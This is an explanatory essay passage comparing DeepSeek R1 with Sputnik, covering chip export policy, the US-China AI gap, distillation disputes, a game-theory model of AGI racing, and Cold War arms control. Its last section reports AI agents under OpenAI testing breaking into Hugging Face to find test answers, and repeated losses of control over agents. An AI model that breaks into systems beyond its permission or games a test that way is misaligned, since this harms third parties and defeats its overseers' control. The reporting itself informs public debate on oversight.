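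Researchers outside the leading companies also learned from R1 that a reasoning model could be trained with a simpler method than many people had assumed. OpenAI had revealed little about how o1 worked, and many thought such a model required large numbers of worked solutions from human experts, or software that explored many lines of reasoning in parallel. DeepSeek gave its model problems with known answers, rewarded it for getting them right, and let it find its own way of reasoning. R1-Zero learned in this way without any human examples of reasoning. The team behind ARC-AGI, a well-known reasoning test, considered R1-Zero "significantly more important than R1", according to a comment on a repost of Amodei's essay, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

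Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all work on this kind of training in 2025 might have been inspired by R1 in some way. OpenAI's staff presumably learned much less, since they had already built o1. Leicht's description of R1 as a fairly marginal technical event may be right for them, and about the cost of training, but not for most other researchers.

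### What Washington did

Trump said on the day of the fall that DeepSeek should be a "wakeup call" for American industry, and that cheaper AI could be a good thing. He did not announce a programme in response. Six days earlier he had presented Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres. Companies had been preparing the plan since well before R1.

The most heated argument was over the 2022 US controls on chip exports to China. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with them and could legally sell it there until the government tightened the rules in October 2023. Critics said DeepSeek's success proved that the controls had failed. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further and argues that scarcity forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Amodei replied to the critics that DeepSeek had plenty of chips, that the controls were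 not the main reason for its innovations, and that the next generation of AI would need millions of chips, which would be very hard to smuggle. A remark by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also supported the case for the controls. He said the company's problem had never been money, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were a problem.

R1 could not settle the argument over whether the chip controls would eventually work. A Chinese company that had bought tens of thousands of good chips before the rules tightened might well have built R1 either way. Most people in Washington came away more convinced of what they already believed.

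R1 may have strengthened the case for US chip controls in April 2025, but policy loosened over the rest of the year. That April, the Trump administration required a licence for selling the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China after the H800 ban. Officials had been considering that step since Biden was president. In May the administration withdrew a much broader Biden rule on chip exports, issued a week before R1's release. In July it agreed to let H20 sales resume, and in December Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell China the more powerful H200.

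Bans on DeepSeek's products owed more to R1. Texas barred the app from state government devices on 31 January, and in February two members of Congress introduced a bill to do the same for federal devices. Congress had banned the Chinese video app TikTok from federal devices in 2022, so legislators had a model, but nobody would have applied it to DeepSeek so quickly if the app had stayed obscure. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader ban on trade in AI technology with China, but it did not advance. A bipartisan bill of June 2025, the No Adversarial AI Act, would have kept most AI from China and other rival countries out of federal agencies. Taboga notes that Congress had still not passed it by August 2026. The annual defence law that Trump signed in December 2025 did ban DeepSeek's AI from Pentagon systems.

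The government's broadest statement on AI that year was the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*. Trump had ordered it on 23 January, three days after R1 came out but before the market fell, to replace the Biden policy he had just revoked. He would have published some kind of plan without DeepSeek, but parts of this one look like a response to it. In the plan, the administration urged American companies to produce leading open models, which earlier American policy had treated with more suspicion, and told a government testing centre to examine Chinese models for censorship and propaganda.

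American companies responded faster, though they too had already made plans. OpenAI released o3-mini, a cheaper reasoning model, on 31 January, but had announced it in December, before R1 came out. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) nonetheless describes the release as a response to R1. OpenAI's release of free, downloadable models that August is easier to connect with DeepSeek, since OpenAI had not published the weights of a major language model since 2019.

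### Why there was no second 1958

*The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, asks why the two shocks led to such different results. After Sputnik, the United States created new agencies and spent much more on science. After DeepSeek, Trump proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by 56 per cent and that of the National Institutes of Health, which pays for medical research, by nearly 40 per cent. Foreign scientists were leaving or staying away. However, according to the post, large technology companies now spend more than $200 billion a year on research and development, which is more than the federal government spends.

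Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts in early 2026, so the contrast is weaker than it looked when the post appeared. But nobody rebuilt American science because of R1, and the history of 1958 suggests some reasons. Scientists and legislators had spent years preparing to ask for federal money before Sputnik gave them the chance. In January 2025, the existing proposals in Washington concerned chip exports, Chinese apps and looser regulation of AI, and a president who wanted to cut university funding had just taken office. R1 was also hard to use as an argument for public spending, because it was best known for how little it had apparently cost.

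The shock also faded quickly. No event like the second Sputnik or the Vanguard explosion renewed it, and by October 2025 Nvidia was worth $5 trillion, more than any company before it.

Others dispute whether R1 deserved the label at all. RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, an essay for a British defence institute, reserves it for a case in which China surpasses the United States. It finds that R1 did not qualify, because Western companies already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques and could copy the rest while using more computing power. The essay describes two ways in which a real Sputnik moment might come about:

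- Chinese companies could put cheap models to better use in factories, cities and offices, until American policymakers slowly realised that they had bet too heavily on building ever larger models.
- Chinese scientists could succeed with a different kind of AI, such as systems modelled more closely on the brain, which the essay says American companies have neglected.

This test is useful for checking whether a rival has taken the lead, but less useful for predicting how people will react. A slow realisation over years would meet the first condition without any single event to mobilize people, while R1 mobilized investors without meeting either condition.

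The Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper objects to the comparison for a different reason. People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026), published that July, argues that Western analysts make the comparison out of a "Cold War mentality" to justify confrontation. It says the Soviet satellite came out of a military contest in which each side guarded its technology, whereas DeepSeek gave its model away for civilian use. It traces this generosity to thousands of years of Chinese thought about harmony.

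The article is right about the open release and that the phrase often serves as an argument for rivalry. Its appeal to ancient philosophy is much less convincing. DeepSeek's founder met the Chinese premier at a government symposium on the day R1 came out, and a company with fewer customers than its rivals has good commercial reasons to give a model away. *Pravda* recognized Sputnik's value only after the uproar in America, whereas by 2026 the *People's Daily* wanted the prestige of DeepSeek's success without the alarm.

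### A gap that outsiders can measure

American analysts in 1960 had to guess at Soviet missile strength from railway lines and factory sizes. Today, anyone with enough computing power can test a published Chinese model, though the results depend on what they measure.

One common method measures how long Chinese companies take to match an American result. In January 2025 Amodei judged V3 equal to American models seven to ten months older. Epoch AI, a research group, combined many tests into a single index and reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months.

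When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it estimated that it was three to six months behind the leading models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government centre assigned under the Action Plan to examine Chinese models, put the gap at about eight months. Some of its tests used unpublished questions, which makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, deliberately or by accident. DeepSeek had an interest in reporting a small gap. The American centre's interest is less obvious, since officials can use a large gap to show that controls work and a small one to ask for stricter controls.

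Rankings based on people's preferences show a smaller gap. Stanford's AI Index uses a public leaderboard on which visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The top American model led the top Chinese one by about 9 per cent in January 2024, less than 2 per cent in February 2025 and 2.7 per cent in March 2026. Voters mostly ask everyday questions that many models answer well, so this method may miss differences on long and difficult tasks.

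How far China trails the United States in AI depends on what is measured. In July 2026 Kimi K3 came third on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI and about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Within days Anthropic released a stronger model. Running the tests on K3 cost 29 per cent less than on OpenAI's best model, but K3 ran at less than half the speed. Moonshot, one of China's leading AI companies, then had to stop accepting new subscribers for a time because it did not have enough chips to serve them.

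OpenRouter is a marketplace that lets software developers switch easily between models. Taboga estimates that the closed models of the four main American companies handled 64 per cent of its traffic in the week R1 came out and 23 per cent in July 2026. Traffic to those models still grew almost fortyfold, because OpenRouter's total traffic grew more than a hundredfold. The figures probably overstate the shift, because developers on OpenRouter care a lot about price and many large customers buy directly from the American companies. They are still relevant to RUSI's first condition, which is about use rather than test scores.

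These estimates disagree by months, whereas the American forecast of Soviet missiles for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. But outsiders cannot test the stronger models that American companies keep in-house, or those that Chinese companies have not released. Counting a rival's chips is closer to the old problem of counting missiles. The figure of 50,000 for DeepSeek came from industry analysts, not the company, and Amodei first described them all as H100s, the best type, then corrected himself because the reports described a mixture. Outsiders also still have to estimate what a rival will build next year.

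### Did Chinese companies copy their way up?

Measuring a gap also doesn't show how a company closed it. One way is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. The technique is standard, and DeepSeek openly used it to improve V3 with answers from its own R1 models. American companies object when others distill their models, because their terms of service forbid customers to use the outputs to build competitors.

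Two days after the market fell, OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek might have "inappropriately distilled" its models. During peer review of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published that September, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI. It acknowledged that V3 had learned from web pages, some of which would have contained text from other companies' models. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer who reviewed the paper, could not rule out copying, but noted that other laboratories had obtained good results with DeepSeek's method without such copying.

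Anthropic made more specific accusations in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such material to train K3.

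On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported in November that an American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up as far as they had. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a normal technique in talks that July.

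Taboga gives a technical reason to doubt that copying explains everything. A model that has only imitated a stronger one may be unable to recover from a mistake the stronger one would not have made. If it has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step, it will go wrong at least once in about 10 per cent of ten-step tasks and 87 per cent of 200-step tasks. American companies also hide much of their models' reasoning, which is the most useful part to copy. Distillation should therefore help more with short test questions than with long tasks, and a company that relied on it would look closer to the frontier on tests than in practice. K3 did well on tests of long office tasks, which suggests Moonshot did a good deal more than copy answers.

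The dispute affects policy more than it affects the measurements. Testing a finished model can show customers how well it works, which is all they need to know to choose one, but it can't show how far behind Chinese companies would fall if they lost access to American models. Officials need to know that to decide whether to restrict access.

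## What such shocks push people toward: racing, restraint or nothing

Sputnik helped bring about both racing, where a government tries to get ahead of a rival by building faster, and restraint, where governments try to slow or limit the technology itself. The racing response was the education act that Congress was finishing in August 1958. That same month, in talks aimed at restraint, American and Soviet scientists in Geneva agreed on a way to check whether countries were obeying a ban on nuclear tests.

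Whether people race or hold back may depend on what they think the threat is. They will want to overtake a dangerous rival, but if they see a technology that could hurt everyone, whoever builds it, they will want to limit it. Americans mostly treated Sputnik and DeepSeek's R1 as news about a rival, and the spending laws of 1958 and the bans on Chinese AI in 2025 fit that view. The alarm of 2023 was largely about AI itself, and governments responded with a summit and institutes to test models.

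Another explanation is that politicians under pressure adopt whatever proposals are ready. A third is that companies, armed services and agencies promote the response that benefits them. The three are hard to separate, because people who expect to gain from a policy often write the proposal and describe the threat to fit it.

### How companies used the race with China

American AI companies had been warning about China for years before R1 came out. Transformer cites a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018, when senators were questioning Mark Zuckerberg about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned that limits on facial recognition would leave Americans behind their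 Chinese competitors.

The argument has also helped to defeat regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that a bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. In its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every request, including looser copyright rules for training data. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that people can get anything done by attaching the word China to it.

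R1 gave these campaigns a new example. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said it proved that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which he had done on the day R1 came out. The day after the release, Alexandr Wang, the head of the defence contractor Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War" and linking to a five-point plan. The market didn't fall until almost a week later, so Wang can hardly have been responding to the uproar.

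People who agreed that the United States was racing China still wanted opposite policies. Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the controls misguided and said America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Nvidia's financial interest easily explains its position. Anthropic's motive is less clear, because controls would hold back its Chinese competitors but also follow from its stated fears about AI in the hands of an authoritarian government.

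Transformer has a stake in the argument too. The article draws on a paper its author co-wrote, and the magazine discloses that its main funder also funded research groups that influenced the Biden administration's export controls. But the article's evidence about China is easy to check. China's main plan for using AI in its economy doesn't mention AGI, and the government has not gathered computing power in one place, as a crash programme would probably require. Several Chinese companies do want to build AGI, and in the five-year plan published in March 2026, the government cautiously says it will explore ways to develop general AI.

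Talk of a race can also help start one. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the American plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" made it very hard to argue for safety measures in China.

### When speed is the right answer

Many advocates of racing sincerely believe that advanced AI could give one country a decisive military advantage, and their argument does not depend on who profits. Dario Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. If China would continue whatever the United States did, an American pause would give China the lead without removing the danger. In a 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that a group of democracies build quickly, restrict their rivals' access to chips, and then offer to share AI's economic benefits with countries that cooperate.

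A country can be right to hurry even when it misjudges the size of a danger. British scientists began developing radar for air defence in 1935, and by the outbreak of war in 1939 the country had a chain of radar stations along its southern and eastern coasts. Officials had badly overestimated how many people German bombers would kill in the first weeks of the war, but the threat was real, and radar helped the Royal Air Force win the Battle of Britain in 1940.

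Radar, however, posed no danger to the people who built it. If switching on the stations had carried a one in five chance of destroying both Britain and Germany, the case for hurrying would have been much weaker. Many advocates of racing accept that advanced AI poses some risk of this kind, so they have to show that losing to a rival would be worse than the accidents that haste makes more likely.

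### What a warning needs in order to restrain people

The 2026 essay that compared the Ukrainian blackout with the Colonial Pipeline attack lists eight conditions for an AI warning shot to work. The event has to be likely, and to happen while there is still time to respond. People must feel its effects, experience it as a single sudden event, and blame AI for it. It must also be unexpected and create a backlash against AI development, and a suitable policy response must already be available.

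An event that tells experts little can still count as unexpected if it surprises the people whose action matters, as Sputnik surprised most of Congress. An AI researcher may therefore be right that an accident revealed nothing new, but that judgment may be a poor guide to how legislators will react.

Frequent public warnings can make this condition harder to meet. According to the essay, people have read about cyberattacks for years and seen them in films, so another attack may have to be unusually harmful to surprise anyone. But the condition may be too strict, because the ten legislators in the earlier example could all act after an event each had predicted, if it changed what they expected of one another.

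The essay is most doubtful that a shock would cause a backlash against AI. If someone used AI to engineer a pandemic, investigators might never prove that AI was involved, and governments would want more AI to help design vaccines. After a cyberattack, companies might buy AI tools to defend themselves. People may also do very little in response to a shock. COVID-19 caused at least 15 million deaths, but in the essay's view governments have since neglected fairly obvious precautions, such as stockpiling protective equipment and testing sewage for new diseases.

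The essay favours an immediate halt to developing more powerful general AI, which would probably require backlash. More modest restraint may not require it, since governments have limited nuclear weapons several times while still convinced that they needed them.

The condition the essay calls "response availability" resembles Kingdon's account of waiting proposals. A crisis helps a policy most when the policy is well worked out, its advocates are well placed, and easier measures have already failed. The essay leaves this condition out when it grades possible events because the condition depends little on which event occurs. Advocates can do more beforehand about this condition than about any other. But advocates of racing can prepare too, and Wang had his plan ready before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek.

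### A model in which danger does not slow the race

Fear of a shared disaster might seem likely to slow both sides in a race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that under certain conditions it makes no difference. In this model, two countries are each able to deploy AGI. The first to do so is the leader, and the other is the follower. The model uses five quantities:

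- V is the value of AGI if it works safely.
- π is the probability that it does.
- D is the cost of a catastrophe to each country, whichever one causes it.
- I is the leader's cost of deploying.
- S is the share of the value that goes to the follower.

The leader's expected payoff is (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I. The follower's is SπV − (1 − π)D. Both contain the same catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better by (1 − 2S)πV − I, whatever the size of D.

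Suppose, using invented numbers, that V is 100, π is 0.8, I is 10 and the follower gets nothing.

| | Catastrophe costs 1,000 | Catastrophe costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 80 − 200 − 10 = −130 | 80 − 400 − 10 = −330 |
| Follower | −200 | −400 |
| Advantage of leading | 70 | 70 |

Both countries would be better off if neither deployed, since both would then get zero. But a country that is certain its rival is about to deploy prefers losing 130 to losing 200, so it goes first. Tan calls the range of V where this happens the "suicide region". If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, the region runs from 12.5 to 262.5. Above the lower limit, leading beats following, and above the upper one, deploying is worth the risk in its own right. Doubling the loss raises the upper limit to 512.5 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

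A warning can even speed up the race if each side thinks itself the more careful. Suppose a country believes that its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. Going first would then cut the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points. If the country puts the loss from a catastrophe at 1,000, that cut is worth 100, and the other benefits of leading add 70, for a total advantage of 170. If a warning leads it to put the loss at 2,000, the advantage rises to 270, so the more it fears disaster, the more reason it has to hurry. A warning would have the opposite effect on a country that trusted its rival more than itself, but such countries are presumably rare.

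Tan concludes that warning shots alone will not deter the race. This conclusion treats a warning shot as information about D, the cost of a catastrophe. An AI system that escaped its developers' control would be better evidence about π, the chance that things go well, than about D. If both countries cut their estimate of π from 0.8 to 0.4, the advantage of leading in the original example would fall from 70 to 30. That drop would restrain both countries somewhat, but it would not stop either of them as long as the prize is so much larger than the cost of deploying.

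The result depends mostly on the assumption that if one country waits, the other deploys. If a country instead thinks its rival will go ahead with probability q, its expected loss from waiting is q(1 − π)D, and D no longer cancels. With the numbers in the table, going first is better only if q is above 65 per cent, or above 82.5 per cent if a warning doubles D. A frightening event can then restrain a country that is unsure about its rival, and will do so more easily if each government can see that the other is frightened too.

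Tan recognises that rivals do not always behave this way. In a nuclear standoff, a country that holds its fire can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to wait. Tan also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, in which both sides can agree on restraint before a race has begun if they fear a catastrophe more than they want the advantage of being first. Whether the United States and China are already past that point depends on the two governments and cannot be derived from a model.

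The example also depends on the winner taking nearly everything. If the follower received 44 per cent of the value, leading would no longer be better. Chinese companies have so far matched American models within months and found plenty of customers, although Tan's argument concerns a future system that might give its owner lasting control.

Tan proposes changing the payoffs directly, through a treaty to share the gains from AGI and a penalty that falls only on the country or company that deploys an unsafe system. In Tan's example, a penalty of 350 would cancel the advantage of leading, because it would apply one time in five and so average 70. Developers would have to set the money aside in advance, since nobody could collect it after a global catastrophe. Tan accepts that no developer could set aside enough to cover the end of the world, but thinks smaller sums would still help prevent lesser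 disasters. On this view, a warning shot works only if it leads governments to adopt such measures.

### Geneva, 1958

Sputnik clearly came from a threatening rival, yet it also helped supporters of a nuclear test ban. Before the launch, Eisenhower's advice on testing came mainly from Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and physicists such as Edward Teller, who all opposed a ban. After it, he began to hear from scientists who disagreed. In late October 1957 Isidor Rabi, who had suggested two weeks earlier that Eisenhower appoint a science adviser, told him that an early ban would preserve an American lead in warhead design.

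James Killian, the new science adviser, arranged for the physicist Hans Bethe to lead a study of whether the United States could detect secret Soviet nuclear tests. In April 1958 Killian's committee advised Eisenhower that a test ban would on balance benefit the United States. Later that month Eisenhower proposed to Khrushchev that experts from both sides meet to discuss the technical problems, and Khrushchev agreed.

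The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. James Fisk of Bell Laboratories, a member of Killian's committee, led the Western group. They agreed that about 170 monitoring posts on land, ten ships and inspections of suspicious sites could detect most explosions down to about five kilotons, roughly a third of the Hiroshima bomb. The day after the talks ended, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year once treaty negotiations began. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing that autumn, and none tested again until September 1961.

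The demand for a nuclear test ban came mostly from fear of radioactive fallout, not from Sputnik. That fear had grown after an American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The Soviet Union put more pressure on Eisenhower in March 1958 by announcing that it was stopping its own tests. Sputnik contributed by bringing scientists who thought a ban practical into the White House, much as it brought other people's proposals to Congress's attention. Benjamin Greene's *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate* (2007) examines how much the president's choice of scientists affected what he thought possible.

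Racing and restraint are also hard to separate in Rabi's argument. He recommended the ban partly as a way to stay ahead, so even a president who cared only about the rivalry could have accepted it.

The Geneva agreement was fragile. American underground tests that autumn produced evidence that the monitoring network would miss more than the experts had thought, and the treaty negotiations stalled over inspections. A separate conference on preventing surprise attack, which dealt more directly with the missiles that worried Americans, met there from November to December and ended without agreement.

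### After the Cuban missile crisis

The crisis of October 1962, which began when the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, led more directly to restraint. Kennedy and Khrushchev had come close to a war neither wanted and had struggled to communicate. One of Khrushchev's letters took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington and be ready to read. At times both governments broadcast their messages by radio because it was quicker than diplomatic channels.

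On 20 June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. On 5 August, the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The hotline and the partial test ban were both older ideas than the Cuban missile crisis. The economist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin had promoted a direct link, and American disarmament proposals had mentioned better communications. Eisenhower had suggested a ban on atmospheric tests alone in 1959. The crisis gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a reason to accept less than they had wanted. They still could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so they left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad.

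The danger the two sides had shared helps explain why they chose restraint, and it fits the nuclear standoff in Tan's paper. Each side had seen that the other wanted to survive and would hold back if it could. But the crisis also encouraged racing. A senior Soviet diplomat told an American negotiator that the Soviet Union would never be caught in such a position again, and it went on to build ICBMs rapidly. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, and nearly all of the later tests were underground.

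### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. The event is a useful comparison with Sputnik and R1 because no foreign rival was involved, so anyone looking for a threat had to choose between the technology and the American company running it.

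According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face's platform over two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents were looking for the answers to a test and had reached five customer datasets. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data, and promised stricter isolation and more monitoring. Few people would have noticed any effect, so the event was much less vivid than the petrol queues of 2021.

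Outsiders may have learned far more from the break-in than OpenAI did. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times during tests but had told the public about only 27 cases. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". The CIA was proud to have foreseen Sputnik in 1957, but having foreseen the attack would be a legal problem for OpenAI, because the state could argue that the company should have prevented it.

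California sued two OpenAI organisations on 16 November under its laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. It wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each organisation. If a court counted one violation per organisation for each incident, the penalties for 80 incidents would total only $400,000. Courts can also count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled, which could make the total far higher. The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding information from state investigators (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI has replied that the case targets a problem facing "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

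A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's law on access to computers. It asked only for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and did not seek damages. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit" but accepted that the break-in was serious (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

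Members of Congress from both parties sent OpenAI separate demands for information in September (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). One was Josh Hawley, the Republican who, after R1, had proposed a ban on AI trade with China. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" and cited recent warnings that AI could threaten human existence. Hawley therefore favoured action against a rival country after R1 and against an American company after the breach, as the first explanation would predict.

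Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, which Altman declined to attend. The day before, Toh (2026) had set out in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* how legislators should examine the failures with a view to regulation. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, asked legislators to consider strict liability when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove that the company was careless. Hawley summarized the idea as "if you break it, you pay for it." Strict liability resembles Tan's penalty on the leader, except that the company would pay after the damage instead of setting money aside beforehand.

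Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told the senators, "These are our warning shots." He recommended independent tests throughout a model's development and closer monitoring. But the senators soon turned to China, although no Chinese company was involved in the break-in. Gary Peters, a Democrat, worried that slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst, a Republican, who also wanted stronger safeguards.

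Ruben Gallego doubted this, asking why a government that tightly restricts the internet and social media would let AI agents run wild in its economy. In terms of the race model, Ernst thought q was close to 1 and Gallego thought it was much lower. They had heard the same evidence about the danger but disagreed about the rival. Party does not explain the disagreement, since Peters and Gallego are both Democrats.

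Diplomats were meanwhile working on a way for the two governments to warn each other. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed to Chinese officials an alert system for AI incidents (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). He kept chip exports out of the discussion. Less than a week later, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and another round of talks by November. Their statements are almost identical, but the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The governments also agreed to work on crisis communications between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

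The break-in did not prompt the two governments' talks on AI, which they had decided to hold before it happened. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported in May that Trump and Xi had agreed to the talks during Trump's visit to China. The incident channel is more plausibly a result of the break-in, since Bessent proposed it two months afterward, when Congress was already asking questions. But neither government's announcement mentioned Hugging Face, and officials already had the Cold War hotline as a model.

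The channel is also much less clearly defined than the hotline was. The 1963 agreement specified the circuits and equipment, and the line opened ten weeks later. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what kind of incident would justify using the new channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The hotline needed no such definition, because both sides would recognise a nuclear crisis. An AI company, however, may not know for days that it has lost control of something, and may prefer not to tell its own government.

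Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that week. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. This agreement, too, had a precedent from before the break-in. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
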